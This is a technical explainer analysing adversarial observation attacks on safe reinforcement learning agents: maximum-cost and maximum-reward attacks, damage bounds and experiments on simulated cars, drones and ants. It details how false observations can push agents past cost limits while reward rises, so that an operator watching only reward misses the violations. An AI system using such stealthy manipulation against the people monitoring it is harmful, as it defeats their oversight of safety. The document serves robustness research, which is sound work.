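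The car must toss the coin once, at the start of each drive, and follow the chosen policy throughout. The expected cost of the mixture is then the weighted average of the two policies' costs. If the car tosses the coin again at every step, the cost can be higher than that of either policy. For example, suppose one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other passes it on the right. Both policies are safe, but a car that keeps switching between them may hit the obstacle.

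A policy that responds only to the current state cannot store the result of the toss. For this proof, Liu and colleagues therefore enlarge the set of policies by adding an indicator, either 0 or 1, that the agent draws at the start and keeps until the end. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) includes the same device in its definition of a policy. The agent draws one deterministic policy at the start of a run and follows it forever, and an optimal agent never needs to choose among more than two policies.

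An agent that can use any policy doesn't need the indicator. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* relies on an older theorem about occupation measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. The average of two policies' occupation measures is the occupation measure of some third policy that needs no memory. Expected reward and cost depend only on these frequencies, so the third policy has the same expected reward and cost as the mixture.

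The third policy takes each action as often as the mixture would in that state. Just before the obstacle, it turns left or right with equal probability. Once the car is on the left, the third policy keeps it there, because only the left-hand policy could have brought it there. It can therefore use the car's position instead of the indicator.

But the networks researchers train may be unable to represent such a policy. Liu and colleagues use Gaussian policies, and a Gaussian centred between left and right gives the highest probability to driving straight ahead, the one action the car must avoid.

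Lemma 2 can fail when the set of policies is too small. If the car in the four-action task could not randomise, its best feasible choice would be to drive slowly, at a cost of 0. Driving fast would still be tempting, but the car would use none of its cost limit of 5.

Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* that continuous tasks can avoid this problem. They assume that each individual state has zero probability, both at the start and after a transition, which is plausible for a physical system with continuous noise. Deterministic policies can then achieve every combination of expected reward and cost that randomised ones can, because the randomness of the environment replaces the coin. For example, a car with a random starting position could drive fast only if it started in the leftmost quarter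 of the possible range.

Liu and colleagues argue more simply that the indicator is usually unnecessary because, in most environments, the achievable combinations of reward and cost form a connected set, so some policy has a cost of exactly κ. Connectedness guarantees that such a policy exists, but not that it is optimal. For example, if a network could change from slow to fast driving only by way of erratic driving, its policies with a cost of 5 might earn less than slow driving does at no cost. This can't happen if the set is convex, because any average of two achievable combinations is then achievable too.

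### The price of extra reward

Proposition 1 guarantees that the cost exceeds the limit, but not by how much. Liu and colleagues do not give a minimum excess, but one follows in a few steps from the standard duality theory of CMDPs.

Let R(k) be the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve with an expected cost of at most k. In the four-action task, R(k) is 4 + 0.3k until k reaches 20, and 10 from then on. The curve is concave, so each extra unit of permitted cost adds no more reward than the one before. This is again because policies can be mixed. If one policy is best for a limit of 0 and another for a limit of 10, choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives the average of their rewards at an expected cost of at most 5, so R(5) is at least that average. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* proves this concavity as a step toward its main theorem.

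The Lagrange multiplier λ for the limit κ is the slope of the curve at κ. It is the extra reward the agent could earn per unit of cost if the designer relaxed the limit slightly. Economists call this a shadow price. *CLAUSE* (2025) interprets multipliers the same way in a question-answering system with budgets for graph edges, interaction steps and text. Each multiplier there gives the accuracy gained by relaxing one budget.

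A concave curve never rises above its tangent, so

R(k) ≤ R(κ) + λ(k − κ).

Now suppose that an attack raises the optimal agent's reward by Δ and brings its expected cost to k. The attacked policy earns R(κ) + Δ, and no policy with that cost can earn more than R(k). Therefore Δ ≤ λ(k − κ), or

V_c(π*∘ν) − κ ≥ Δ/λ.

The excess cost is at least the gain in reward divided by the multiplier λ. This result requires the usual conditions for duality, which are bounded rewards and at least one policy with a cost strictly below κ. It also requires λ to be above zero, which always holds in a tempting problem. If λ, the slope at κ, were zero, the concave curve could not rise beyond κ, and no policy would earn more than π*.

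In the four-action task, λ is 0.3. The attack that makes the car drive fast raises its reward by 4.5, so the excess cost must be at least 4.5/0.3 = 15. The actual excess is 20 − 5 = 15, which equals the bound because the curve is a straight line between slow and fast driving.

An attack can easily exceed the bound. Suppose the car could also race, for a reward of 12 and a cost of 60. Racing adds so little reward for its cost that the optimal policy and λ stay the same, but a maximum-reward attack would make the car race if it could. The reward would rise by 6.5, which gives a bound of about 22, but the actual excess would be 55. The slope of the curve between fast driving and racing is only 0.05, so the last 2 units of reward add 40 units of cost.

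A given gain in reward therefore guarantees more excess cost when λ is small. With λ at 0.3, each unit of extra reward brings at least 3.3 units of excess cost. With λ at 10, it might bring only 0.1. Because the curve is concave, tightening the limit can raise λ but never lower it. A stricter limit leaves the attacker more reward to collect, but each unit may guarantee less excess cost.

For instance, with racing available and a cost limit of 40, the optimal car would earn 11 units of reward, and λ would be 0.05. The racing attack would add only 1 unit of reward and exceed the limit by 20. Under the limit of 5, it added 6.5 units and exceeded the limit by 55, or about 8.5 units of excess cost per unit of reward gained.

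### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, report that training is often unstable near the cost limit and that performance suffers. Their remedy includes an incentive to stay inside the limit before the agent reaches it. An agent that stops short of the limit can usually still earn more reward safely, so an attack can raise its reward without making it unsafe.

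Liu and colleagues attacked a Car-Run agent that they had trained against maximum-cost attacks. The maximum-reward attack raised its average reward from 506 to 549, but the agent stayed safe, with an average cost of only 0.02 against a limit of 5. Their ordinary safe agents earned 561 in the same task without an attack and also stayed within the limit, so the best feasible reward is at least about 561. The attacked agent earned less than that, so its policy was not tempting, and its low cost is consistent with Proposition 1.

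The bound extends to such agents. If an agent earns g less than the optimal policy, the first g units of any gain only bring it up to the best feasible reward. Measured from the agent's own reward, a gain of Δ guarantees an excess cost of at least

(Δ − g)/λ.

When Δ is smaller than g, the bound is negative and gives no guarantee. Suppose the car in the four-action task has learned only to drive slowly, so that g is 1.5. A false observation that makes it drive fast one time in six raises its reward by 1, from 4 to 5, and its cost from 0 to 3.3, which is within the limit. A false observation that makes it drive fast every time raises its reward by 6, and the bound is (6 − 1.5)/0.3 = 15, as before.

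In a real task nobody knows V_r(π*), so nobody knows g. The reward of the best safe agent found so far is only a lower bound on V_r(π*). An operator who sees reward rise cannot tell from that alone whether the agent has found more reward within the limit or has begun to break it.

Lemma 2 also describes trained agents poorly. The ordinary Car-Run agents had an average cost of 0.16, so an attack had to add nearly 5 units to exceed the limit.

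### Policies outside the agent's class

Even an agent with the best network available may not meet the conditions of Proposition 1, which require the attacked policy to belong to the class of policies over which the agent was optimal. This always holds if the class contains every possible policy, but if it contains only the policies a certain network can compute, an attacker may produce behaviour that the network could not have learned on its own.

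Suppose a road has three sections, and section 2 is a sharp bend. Driving fast is safe on sections 1 and 3 but breaks the limit on section 2. The car's network can only learn rules of the form "drive fast up to section n, then slowly", so its best safe rule is to drive fast on section 1 and slowly after that. Now an attacker reports section 3 to the car as section 1. The car drives fast on both straight sections and slowly round the bend, so its reward rises and its cost stays the same. The attacked policy is safe and earns more reward than any safe policy in the class the network can represent. Lemma 1 does not apply to it because it lies outside that class.

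Large networks are much more flexible than this, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* puts a figure on what flexibility is worth. Suppose that for every possible policy the network can produce one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most δ in total in any state. The optimum of the penalised problem, when only the network's policies are available, is then lower than the true constrained optimum by at most

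(B_r + λB_c) δ/(1 − γ),

where B_r and B_c are the largest reward and cost in a single step, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With B_r and B_c at 1, λ at 0.3, δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.995, the loss is at most 2.6, out of a possible total reward of 200.

In the paper's task with two bridges, coarser policies widened the gap between the penalised and the constrained optimum. The experimenters made the policies coarser by grouping neighbouring squares, so that the agent had to act the same way throughout each group. With very coarse groups, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

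The theorem is reassuring only if δ is small, and according to the paper, it may not be in most published work. The networks in that work usually output only the mean of the action distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate every policy. These networks include the Gaussian agents of Liu and colleagues. For those agents, Proposition 1 gives good reason to expect that a large rise in reward will bring violations, but it does not prove that it will.

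### When the attack cannot raise reward

Proposition 1 applies only if the attack raises reward. Liu and colleagues require a perturbation set large enough for this, but for some policies no set is large enough. For example, no perturbation can affect a car that steers the same way whatever its readings. If an attacker in the four-action task could trigger only braking and swerving, the highest reward would come from leaving the observation alone, and the car's cost would stay at 5.

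The true observation is always in the perturbation set, so a perfect maximum-reward attack never lowers reward. A practical attack relies on a learned critic and may lower reward by mistake. The cost could then rise or fall, since neither the proposition nor the price bound covers a fall in reward.

### Averages and single drives

All these results concern expected cost, as Liu and colleagues stress for Lemma 2. Without an attacker, the optimal four-action car has a cost of 0 on three quarters of its drives and 20 on the rest. An attack that makes the car drive fast every time is easy to see in the costs, because every drive then has a cost of 20.

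A weaker attack is much harder to detect. Suppose a false observation makes the car drive fast 30 per cent of the time instead of 25. Its expected reward rises from 5.5 to 5.8 and its expected cost from 5 to 6, so it is now unsafe. Since 70 per cent of its drives still incur no cost, an operator would need to record the cost of several hundred drives to detect the change reliably.

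## How do maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks work, and what is proved about them?

Liu and colleagues define their two attacks as the solutions of two optimisation problems:

ν_MC = the ν that maximises V_c(π∘ν),

ν_MR = the ν that maximises V_r(π∘ν).

In both attacks, the adversary ν can replace the true state s with any false observation in the perturbation set B(s), and π∘ν denotes the attacked policy. The maximum-cost attack maximizes cost to cause safety violations directly. The maximum-reward attack maximizes reward and ignores cost, relying on tempting policies being unsafe.

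The four-action task, in which the attacker can make the car brake, drive fast or swerve, shows the difference.

| Attack | Induced behaviour | Cost | Reward | Effectiveness | Reward stealthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slow 75%, fast 25% | 5 | 5.5 | – | – |
| Maximum reward | Fast | 20 | 10 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Maximum cost | Swerve | 40 | 1 | 35 | −4.5 |

The maximum-cost attack causes twice as much cost, but it lowers reward from 5.5 to 1, so it is effective but not stealthy.

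An attacker might instead want to maximize cost without any loss of reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) sets roughly this goal for attacks on teams of safe agents, but allows reward to fall by up to a set tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, the best attack on the four-action car randomly makes it swerve half the time and drive fast the other half, for a reward of 5.5 and a cost of 30. No single false observation does as well, because swerving alone loses reward and driving fast alone gives a cost of only 20. The attack that Zhu and colleagues run follows either a cost critic or a reward critic instead of solving this constrained problem, and they check afterwards whether reward has fallen.

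### The attacker's own decision process

In a task with more than one step, the strongest attacker has to plan, as SA-RL and PA-AD do. Zhang and colleagues showed that when the agent is fixed, planning an attack to minimise its reward is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Liu and colleagues adapt this formulation to their maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks.

In state s, the attacker's action is to choose a false observation s̃. The agent responds by drawing a real action from π(·|s̃), and the world moves on. From the attacker's side, the agent is just part of the environment, so the two sources of chance combine into one transition probability:

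p̂(s′|s,s̃) = Σₐ π(a|s̃) p(s′|s,a).

The attacker's reward is the agent's cost in a maximum-cost attack and the agent's reward in a maximum-reward attack. A large penalty keeps the attacker from choosing an observation s̃ outside the perturbation set B(s).

Theorem 1 follows from the standard theory of such problems. Some optimal attacker is deterministic, meaning it always picks the same false observation in the same state, and no randomising attacker does better. Choosing at random between two false observations gives an average of their expected costs, which is never more than the higher of the two. The half-and-half attack on the four-action car is consistent with this because its condition on reward makes the attacker's problem constrained. Constrained problems sometimes require a random choice, as in the example of the fork with a fast and a slow road.

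The same theory implies that if the agent is fixed and responds only to its current observation, an attacker who remembers the whole drive can't cause more expected discounted cost than the best attacker who remembers nothing. This changes if the drive has a fixed length, because the best attack can then depend on how many steps are left. For example, with two steps left, the attacker gains nothing by steering the car towards a danger ten steps away.

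Liu and colleagues write the proof with sums, as one would for a finite number of states and actions. With continuous observations, a best perturbation might not exist, just as there is no largest number below 1. The usual remedy is to assume that the perturbation set includes its boundary and that the policy and the environment respond continuously. The perturbation sets in their experiments do include their boundaries, and neural-network policies normally respond continuously.

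### Computing the worst case

To find the best attack exactly, one can start with a guess V(s) of the worst future cost from each state and improve it with the following operator:

(T V)(s) = max over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|s̃) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [c(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

For each state and each allowed false observation, the operator computes the expected cost of the next step plus the discounted estimate of later costs. The highest total for each state becomes its new estimate. The true worst-case cost is the only estimate that the operator leaves unchanged. For the maximum-reward attack, the reward r replaces the cost c. Zhang and colleagues had earlier used the same operator with rewards, taking the minimum instead of the maximum.

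Repeating the operator always leads to the right answer because it is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses U and V differ by at most d in any state. For a given false observation, the immediate cost is the same under both, so the totals differ by γ times the average difference between U and V at the next state, which is at most γd. Since this holds for every false observation, the maximum totals also differ by at most γd.

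Each round therefore multiplies the largest possible error by γ. With γ at 0.995 and a cost of at most 1 per step, discounted cost can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 200, so an initial guess of zero is wrong by at most 200. It takes about 1,060 rounds to guarantee an error below 1.

A computer can do this easily for a task with a few hundred states. But the state of the simulated four-legged robot that Sun and colleagues attacked is described by 111 numbers, and no one can list every combination of their values, let alone every false observation for each combination.

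### The attack in practice

Liu and colleagues therefore replace the long-term problem with a separate search at each step:

ν(s) = the s̃ in B(s) that maximises the average of Q(s,a) over actions a drawn from π(·|s̃).

Here Q is a cost critic for the maximum-cost attack and a reward critic for the maximum-reward attack. The search is the critic-based one from attacks on standard agents, turned uphill. Starting from the true state, it repeats the update

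s̃ ← Proj[s̃ + η ∇Q(s, π(s̃))].

The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the false observation s̃, and Proj moves s̃ back into the perturbation set if a step takes it outside. For example, suppose the true distance to the lane edge is 0.20 and ε is 0.05. If a step takes the false reading to 0.27, the projection brings it back to 0.25.

The critic's first input remains the true state s, as in the corrected attack on standard agents. Liu and colleagues add that a critic may be unreliable at states it has never seen, so evaluating it at the false observation s̃ would make the search less stable. They allow up to 200 updates per false observation and stop early once both s̃ and the critic's value barely change. In practice, a few updates are usually enough, and the search takes less than 10 milliseconds.

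Their printed update has a minus sign where there should be a plus. Followed literally, it would lower the critic's value, so the maximum-reward attack would minimise reward and the maximum-cost attack would reduce cost. The text beside it also names the reward critic for both attacks. These look like errors in the write-up, since the attacks raised cost sharply in the experiments. Zhu and colleagues write the corresponding step as gradient ascent.

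The attack also splits the search into two stages. It first uses the critic to find a harmful target action, then looks for the false observation that brings the policy's output closest to that target. In a team of agents, it chooses the target assuming that the agents it can't deceive will adjust their actions, within limits, to reduce the damage.

The split can weaken the attack when no allowed false observation produces the target action. Suppose the critic predicts the highest cost for a steering command of 1, but false observations can only produce commands between −0.3 and 0.3. The second stage picks 0.3 because it is closest to 1, even if −0.3 would lead to a higher cost.

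### Why the practical attack can miss the worst case

The attack is myopic because the critic used in this search estimates values for the unattacked policy. Liu and colleagues trained the reward and cost critics separately, because PPO doesn't supply them. They fitted the cost critic so that Q_c(s,a) matches c + γQ_c(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes at s′ when it sees the true observation. The critic's predictions therefore leave out everything the attacker will do from the next step on.

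Suppose a car is in the middle of its lane, and the attacker can make it do one of three things:

- carry on, at no cost;
- clip a traffic cone, which costs 1 and ends the drive;
- drift to the edge of the road, at no immediate cost.

At the edge, an unattacked car would steer back safely, but an attacked one can be made to drive into a ditch, at a cost of 10. The critic for the unattacked policy gives 0 for carrying on, 1 for the cone and 0 for drifting, so the practical attack picks the cone, for a total cost of 1. The best attack lets the car drift and then sends it into the ditch, for a total cost of 10, ignoring discounting.

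The practical attack is one round of policy improvement in the attacker's decision process. The attacker starts from the policy "never interfere", calculates the value of every choice under that policy, and switches to the best choice in each state. To reach the optimum, the attacker would have to train a new critic for the attacked car and improve again. In the example, one more round is enough. After the first round, the attacker already chooses the ditch at the edge, so the new critic gives drifting a value of 10, and the attacker picks drifting in the second round.

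If the critic and the search are exact, the true observation is always among the options in a single round, so the attack never picks an action distribution that the critic rates as worse for the attacker than the unattacked one. By the standard policy improvement theorem, the maximum-cost attack therefore never lowers expected cost from any state. If it can't raise cost from any state, no other attack can either. But it may raise cost by much less than the worst-case attack would, as with the cone.

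Sun and colleagues likewise prove that, for attacks that lower reward, a search using the unattacked policy's Q-values can miss the strongest attack. In their counterexample, the agent chooses between two branches and then makes one more choice. To use illustrative numbers, suppose the left branch is worth 8 to an unattacked agent but only 2 to an attacked one, while the right branch is worth 6 and 5 respectively. The search steers the agent right because that branch has the lower Q-value, and the agent gets 5. The strongest attack steers it left, where it gets 2.

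Liu and colleagues overlook this difference when they try to prove that the cost under the maximum-cost attack is the fixed point of the operator T. In the proof, they define the attack using the unattacked policy's critic, but a few lines later they treat the attack's choices as optimal given the attacked policy's future costs. These choices differ in the cone example. The result holds for the exact attack defined at the start of this section, but not in general for the one they ran. This gap weakens the guarantees they derive for agents trained under attack, but it doesn't affect the proof that extra reward makes an optimal agent unsafe.

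An attacker could close the gap by learning to solve the full decision process, as SA-RL and PA-AD do for attacks on reward. A maximum-cost version would only need to use the agent's cost as the attacker's reward. But Sun and colleagues stress that a method may not find the strongest attack in practice, even if that attack is its ideal solution.

Their results support this. They tried 216 combinations of training settings for SA-RL on a simulated walking robot that earned a reward of 4,472 without an attack. Most combinations left the reward between 4,000 and 4,500, and only one brought it below 2,000. On another robot, SA-RL reduced the reward to −660 and PA-AD only to −356. Both methods are meant to find the strongest attack, so PA-AD must have failed to find it on that robot.

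### Signs of the gap in experiments

By definition, an exact maximum-cost attack causes at least as much expected cost as any other attack in the same perturbation set. Yet Liu and colleagues found that the maximum-reward attack often caused more cost than the maximum-cost attack. In Ant-Run, where a four-legged robot runs between two boundaries, the average cost was 66 under the maximum-cost attack and 121 under the maximum-reward attack.

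Discounting might account for some of this, since the theorems discount later costs and the experiments add them up at full weight. Each run lasts 200 steps, and with discounting the last step counts only 37 per cent as much as the first. If each step incurs a cost of at most 1, the 66 units come to at most 56 after discounting, even if they all fall at the start, and the 121 units come to at least 61, even if they all fall at the end, so discounting alone could not reverse the order.

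A robot that leaves the track while speeding incurs a cost of 2 in one step, so a reversal is possible in principle, but only if the violations are bunched this tightly. The exact attack is also optimized for an endless run, so it might delay some violations until after step 200, when they are no longer counted. A more likely explanation is that the practical attack fell short of the optimum.

The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks had almost identical effects on reward and cost in Car-Run. One reason may be that an ideal safe agent chooses the action that maximises the combined score Q_r − λQ_c. Unless that action is at the end of its range, any reward gained by changing it slightly is offset by λ times the added cost, so the gradient of Q_r is λ times the gradient of Q_c. If λ is above zero, the two attacks therefore start their searches in the same direction.

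Many trained agents, though, stay some distance from the point where costs begin. When a robot is running well below the speed limit, going slightly faster earns more reward and still costs nothing. The cost critic's estimate is then flat, which gives the search no direction, while the reward critic's estimate rises with speed. The maximum-reward attack can push the robot a little faster at every step until it breaks the limit, even though neither attack plans ahead. The more harmful attack would then depend on the task and the agent. In a robot-hand task used by Zhu and colleagues, the maximum-cost attack caused more cost in 10 of 12 comparisons, but attacks guided by reward caused more in a running task.

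They also report that a larger ε did not always make an attack stronger. With two or three deceived agents, their attacks worked best at an ε of about 0.06. An exact attack can't weaken as ε grows, because the larger perturbation set contains every false observation in the smaller one. A search based on gradients and an imperfect critic can weaken, because with a larger ε it can go further in a direction that the critic wrongly rates as harmful, or stop at a different local maximum.

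### Bounds on the damage

Theorems 2 and 3 approach the problem from the other side and give upper limits on the cost that any attack can cause. Theorem 2 covers a single false observation. If the attacker deceives the agent once, in state s, and the agent sees true observations from then on, its expected future cost rises by at most

2Lε (p_s C_m + γC_m/(1 − γ)).

L measures how smooth the policy is. If two observations are a distance d apart, the total variation distance between the agent's action distributions is at most Ld. An attacker who can move an observation by at most ε can therefore change the distribution by at most Lε. The bracket is the most that a change of action could add to the total cost. C_m is the largest cost of a single step, and p_s is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state on the next step. The last term assumes that every later step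 also incurs the largest cost.

With γ = 0.995, C_m = 1, L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the perturbation size Liu and colleagues used for cars, the bound is 20 if some action is certain to lead to an unsafe state (p_s = 1) and 19.9 if none can (p_s = 0). They infer from p_s that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. That is good advice, but the bound gives it little support, because p_s changes the result by only half a per cent here.

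Theorem 3 covers an attack at every step. If the agent's cost without an attack is within the limit κ, its cost under attack is at most

κ + 2LεC_m [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²] [max p_s + γ/(1 − γ)],

where max p_s is the highest p_s of any state. The first square bracket adds up the one-step effects over the whole run and allows for the attack taking the agent to states it wouldn't normally visit.

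With the same numbers, the three factors after κ are 0.1, 8,160 and about 200, so the bound exceeds 160,000, while discounted cost can't exceed 200 under any policy, attacked or not. If κ is 5, the bound falls below 200 only when Lε is below about 0.0012. With an ε of 0.05, an attack could then shift only about a tenth of a per cent of the probability from some actions to others.

Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because it shrinks to κ when ε or L is zero. That shows only that the bound is reasonable when there is no attack, and even then an agent's actual cost may be far below κ. The preceding line of their proof implies that the 4 in the formula should be a 2, and Zhu and colleagues print a 2 in their version. The correction lowers the bound to about 84,000 and raises the threshold for Lε to 0.0015.

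A better bound follows from comparing two cars that start together and have the same luck, one attacked and one not. Write x for Lε. At each step, we can match their random choices so that they take the same action with probability at least 1 − x. They incur identical costs until their actions first differ, and from then on the attacked car can incur at most C_m more per step. Adding this up over the run, the rise in expected cost is at most

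xC_m / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − x))].

This never exceeds the possible maximum. When x is 0.05, it is 183, close to 200. x would have to be below about 0.00013 to guarantee a rise of no more than 5.

This bound is the lowest possible using only these quantities, because some tasks reach it. Suppose a single wrong turn puts a car in a ditch permanently, at a cost of 1 per step, and an attack raises the probability of that turn from 0 to 5 per cent at every step. The expected cost then rises by exactly 183. If the car could drive straight out again, the same attack on an equally smooth policy would do far less damage. A useful guarantee therefore has to account for how well the agent recovers from a mistake, which L and ε don't measure.

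Setting L to 1 is also optimistic for many policies. For a Gaussian policy with standard deviation σ, a small shift d in the mean action gives a total variation distance of about 0.4d/σ. If the mean steering command changes by 1 for each unit of change in the observation and σ is 0.1, L is about 4. Less randomness makes L larger. A deterministic policy has no finite L if its action varies continuously with the observation, because even the slightest change in action gives a total variation distance of 1. Researchers often switch off the randomness for testing, as Sun and colleagues did with their simulated robots, and the theorems then give no limit.

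Zhu and colleagues extend both bounds to teams in which the attacker deceives m agents. Their one-step bound grows with m² and with ε, so they suggest that deceiving more agents could do more harm than using larger perturbations. But this is an upper bound, and the actual harm may grow more slowly. For one type of agent in the robot-hand task, their cost-guided attack raised the team's cost by 40 with one deceived agent, 60 with two and 64 with three. Growth with m² would have meant a ninefold increase from one to three.

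## How do the attacks compare in experiments?

Only experiments can show which attack does the most harm. The bounds on damage are too loose to rank the attacks, and the practical versions of the two new attacks can miss the worst case. Liu and colleagues ran five attacks on the same trained agents in six simulated tasks, and a sixth attack in four of them. The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks pushed the average cost over the limit in every task, and in five tasks both caused more cost than any of the others. In the remaining task, Drone-Circle, the maximum action difference (MAD) attack did more harm than either, although it uses no information about cost.

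### The robots and their tasks

Liu and colleagues took three robots and two tasks from *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), a free set of simulated tasks for safe agents. The first robot is a four-wheeled car whose agent sets the wheel speed and steering angle. The second is a quadrotor drone whose agent sets the speed of each rotor. The third, called the ant, has four legs with two motors each.

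All three Run tasks have the same reward and cost as Car-Run, but the speed limit differs between robots.

In the Circle tasks, the robot should move quickly around a circle. Apart from a small term specific to each robot, its reward at each step is

(distance from the centre × speed along the circle) / (1 + distance from the circle).

A robot one unit off the circle gets roughly half the reward of one on the circle at the same speed. The cost is 1 whenever the robot is too far to the left or right of the centre. The safe zone is a strip narrower than the circle, so a safe agent has to cut inside the circle on the left and right, which loses some reward.

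Gronauer also trained standard agents on these tasks, which shows how much the cost limit reduces the reward agents can earn. In the car's Run task, the standard agents' average cost was about 485 in runs of at most 500 steps, which is 19.4 times the benchmark's limit of 25. The best safe agents earned 23 per cent as much reward. In the car's Circle task, the standard agents' cost was about 137, and the best safe agents earned 76 per cent as much reward.

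Liu and colleagues lowered the limit from 25 to 5 and shortened the runs to 100 steps in Drone-Run, 200 in Car-Run and Ant-Run, and 300 in the Circle tasks. For each task they trained five PPO-Lagrangian agents from different random seeds, then ran each agent 50 times under each attack, using the same environment seeds for every attack. The perturbation size ε was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant.

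### Cost under each attack

The simplest attack, random noise, draws each false observation uniformly from the perturbation set. The table gives the average cost per run for agents not trained to resist attacks.

| Task | No attack | Random | Reward-minimising | MAD | Adaptive MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.66 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 3.70 | 184.04 | 184.08 |
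| Drone-Run | 0.00 | 20.53 | 0.00 | 48.30 | 1.76 | 79.00 | 78.82 |
| Ant-Run | 1.30 | 2.24 | 0.03 | 7.13 | 2.53 | 65.56 | 120.68 |
| Car-Circle | 1.32 | 29.56 | – | 4.91 | 21.85 | 38.56 | 89.23 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.55 | 14.26 | – | 42.04 | 29.04 | 24.14 | 20.01 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.47 | 4.86 | 1.17 | 4.90 | 5.26 | 67.43 | 80.59 |

The maximum-reward attack caused clearly more cost than the maximum-cost attack in Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle. The two attacks caused almost the same cost in Car-Run and Drone-Run, probably because neither could push it much higher, so these ties are little evidence about which attack is stronger. In Car-Run, a cost of 184 in 200 steps means a violation on about 92 per cent of the steps, if each violation adds 1 to the cost. In Drone-Run, the maximum-cost attack caused a cost of 79 in 100 steps with a standard deviation of zero, so essentially every run had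 the same number of violations. If the drones need the first few steps to reach the speed limit, they were speeding for almost all the rest of the run.

These costs count violations without measuring how serious they are. In Car-Run, the reward is roughly the distance covered, and it rose by only 11 per cent under the two attacks. If the unattacked car was already driving just below the speed limit, the attacked car was only slightly above it, but for nearly the whole run. In Gronauer's version of the task, standard agents received more than four times as much reward as safe ones, so the attacked agents probably gained only a small part of the extra reward available from speeding. An average cost of 37 times the cost limit may therefore come mostly from mild speeding.

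Random noise made the agents unsafe in four tasks, one more than MAD did. Liu and colleagues note that MAD was less effective than random noise in Car-Circle. It was also less effective in Car-Run, probably because it slowed the car down. The car's reward fell by 11 per cent under MAD, and a slow car doesn't exceed the speed limit. Random noise barely reduced the reward, but it may have made the car's speed fluctuate enough to exceed the limit for a few steps at a time. Sensor errors as large as this noise could make some of these agents unsafe without any attacker.

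### Where waiting helps MAD and where it doesn't

Adaptive MAD, which attacks only in the states with the highest predicted cost, caused more cost than plain MAD in Car-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle, though the difference in Ant-Circle was 0.36, far smaller than the variation between runs. Plain MAD caused more cost in the other three tasks. In Drone-Run it caused a cost of 48.30, compared with 1.76 for adaptive MAD. These results don't support the statement on Liu and colleagues' project page that adaptive MAD performs similarly to or better than plain MAD.

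The benefit of waiting to attack is clearest in Car-Circle. Constant MAD reduced the car's reward from 447 to 181, but the average cost stayed just under the limit. Adaptive MAD reduced the reward only to 407 but raised the cost to 21.85. This fits the explanation that constant interference keeps an agent away from places where a wrong action would be dangerous.

In Drone-Run, by contrast, the unattacked drone had no violations. The attacker sets its threshold by percentile, so even the states with the highest predicted cost may have been safe. An attacker that waited for those states gave up most of its opportunities to attack, and the remaining ones were not much more useful. Constant MAD could push the drone step by step into states it would never have reached without an attack.

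The project page also has videos of the Car-Circle attacks. Under MAD, the car drives badly but stays inside the safe strip, while adaptive MAD and the two new attacks push it over the boundary. A single video may not be typical, because the cost under MAD varies widely between runs, with an average of 4.91 and a standard deviation of 24. For example, 96 runs in 100 with no cost and four with a cost of about 123 each would give those figures. An attack can therefore leave the average within the limit and still cause a few very unsafe runs.

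### The missing reward-minimising tests

The reward-minimising attack greatly reduced the reward of all four groups of agents but left them within the limit. In Drone-Run, reward fell from about 347 to 265 and the cost stayed at zero. In Ant-Circle, the cost fell by 1.53, to 1.17. These results come from a separate evaluation, so the unattacked figures differ somewhat from those in the main comparison.

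Liu and colleagues give no results of this attack for Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, where it might have been more dangerous. In both tasks, other attacks produced low reward and high cost together. MAD, for instance, reduced the drone's reward by more than 60 per cent and raised its cost to 42. An attacker who wants only to lower reward could push the robot well outside the circle, which would also raise its cost. The four reported results show that the attack often fails to make a safe agent unsafe, but the two missing tasks are the most likely exceptions.

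### Reward under each attack

Liu and colleagues conclude that the maximum-reward attack is also stealthy because it maintains or increases reward, which it does in four of the six tasks.

| Task | No attack | Random | MAD | Adaptive MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 553 | 501 | 559 | 625 | 625 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 347 | 351 | 345 | 340 | 359 |
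| Ant-Run | 703 | 700 | 692 | 702 | 693 | 714 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 404 | 181 | 407 | 248 | 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 659 | 265 | 635 | 153 | 122 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 184 | 178 | 185 | 186 | 232 |

Ant-Circle is the best example of what the theory predicts. The maximum-reward attack raised reward by 24 per cent and raised the cost from 4.47 to 80.59. An operator who watched only the reward would have thought the robot was doing unusually well. Reward also rose clearly in Car-Run, but it rose by only 4 per cent in Drone-Run and 2 per cent in Ant-Run.

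The same attack reduced reward by a third in Car-Circle and by 83 per cent in Drone-Circle. An exact maximum-reward attack never lowers reward, so the critic or the one-step search must have led the practical attack to the wrong observations. The attack still raised the car's cost to 89, but an operator would probably notice such a large fall in performance.

These two tasks also limit how far the experiments confirm the theory. The proof that extra reward makes an optimal agent unsafe covers only attacks that raise reward. In Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the attacked agents earned much less reward than they did without an attack, so temptation did not cause their violations. The attack most likely drove them off course.

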